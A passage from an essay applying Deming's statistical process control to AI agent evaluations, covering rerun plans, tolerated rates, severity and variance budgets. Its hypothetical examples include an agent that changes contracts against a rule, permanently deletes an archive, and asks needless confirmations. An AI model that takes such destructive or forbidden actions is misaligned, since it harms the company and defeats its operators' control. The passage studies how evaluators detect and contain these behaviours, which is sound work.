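If that happens, they start with the explanations that are easiest to check. They have the same judge label a mixture of old and new runs without knowing which is which, and they compare the files, tools, settings and model versions recorded for each run. If they find no fault, they run the new version another 200 times with fresh seeds and conclude that the rate has risen if at least 24 of these runs show the behaviour. They also rerun the old version during the same period, mixing its runs with those of the new version. If the old version's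 rate has risen too, the update is probably not responsible.

The second count leaves out the first 100 runs because, as with any outlier, their unusual result was the reason for collecting more.

This plan gives a false alarm on fewer than 1 in 1,000 updates that change nothing, and it detects a doubling of the rate about 71% of the time. A single test of 100 runs with a three-sigma limit would give more false alarms and miss more doublings. Only about 3% of updates that change nothing would need the extra runs. To detect doublings more often, the company needs a larger first set of runs.

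### When variation is itself the fault

Someone responsible for the contracts folder might object to this approach. If the agent must never change a contract, rates of 1% and 2% are both unacceptable, even if 1% is normal for this agent. This person would treat any variation in whether the agent obeys the rule as a defect, and would want the evaluators to act without waiting for 1,000 runs.

Deming would agree with much of this. Shraim quotes him as writing, "A process may be stable, yet turn out faulty items and mistakes." Control limits show whether a process has changed, so a process can stay within them and still produce bad results. Deming considered common causes the more important problem in most factories and complained that managers stopped work once they had removed the special causes. But in the same essay he accepted that, after weighing the cost of a change against its benefit,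 leaving conditions as they are is sometimes the best solution.

The main disagreement is over how to respond to one bad result. Deming considered it tampering to act on a stable process because of a single faulty item. This makes sense for a factory with a known defect rate, where one more faulty item does little harm. But suppose an agent permanently deletes an archive in the first 100 runs anyone has made. The evaluators don't yet know whether the process is stable, and the agent could delete another archive while they wait to find out.

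Adding "do not delete the archive" to the instructions would be the kind of correction Deming warned against, because it responds to one run and may have unpredictable effects on others. Making the archive read-only changes the system for every run, and the company can easily reverse it if a faulty test turns out to have caused the deletion. Making the output deterministic would be a poor remedy. It would remove the variation between runs of the same input, but the agent might then delete the archive on every run of some inputs.

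### The tolerated rate and the severity

Whether to treat a behaviour as ordinary variation or a fault depends on how often the company can accept it and how much harm each occurrence does. Suppose the agent asks for needless confirmation in 8% of jobs, wasting one minute each time, and deletes an archive in 1% of jobs, losing 80 hours each time. Over 1,000 jobs, the needless questions waste 80 minutes and the deletions lose 800 hours. The company can treat the questions as ordinary variation and watch for a change in their rate, but the deletions call for action even if their rate has not changed.

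Nicholson discusses this choice in terms of a variance budget, a term from earlier work for the limit on how much an application's output may vary before someone intervenes. A proposed limit for generated financial figures is 5% in either direction, while creative writing can have a much larger budget. Two users of the same model may also need different budgets. Xu and Wu found that when GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-5.5, instruction-following scores fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring but by only 0.04 points under looser scoring that forgave small format differences. A program that can't read a slightly different format would fail more often after the upgrade, while a person reading the answers might not notice a difference.

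Once the company has set a tolerated rate, a single event can be strong evidence of a fault. The table gives the chance of seeing at least one event in 100 runs if the true rate equalled the tolerated rate.

| Tolerated rate | Chance of at least one event in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| 8% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% |

If the company can tolerate one deleted archive in 100 jobs, a single deletion gives no reason to think the agent exceeds that rate. If it can tolerate only one in 10,000, a single deletion would be very surprising unless the agent exceeded the limit. The evaluators can conclude this without a baseline or a good estimate of the rate. Acting on one event is therefore often consistent with the statistics when the behaviour is severe.

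The tolerated rate has to apply to the same conditions as the test. If evaluators switched off the safety filters or chose the hardest of many tasks, one event shows only that the rate is too high under those conditions, and the rate in ordinary use could be much lower. As with any outlier, they also need to rule out a mistake by the judge. A company can restrict the agent while the evaluators check.

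The same figures make it hard to prove that a repair has worked. After rewriting the agent's instructions, the evaluators would need about 30,000 runs without a deletion to show, with 95% confidence, that the deletion rate was below one in 10,000. If the archive is read-only and the agent can't change that setting, they can test the restriction directly by trying to delete a file with the agent's permissions.
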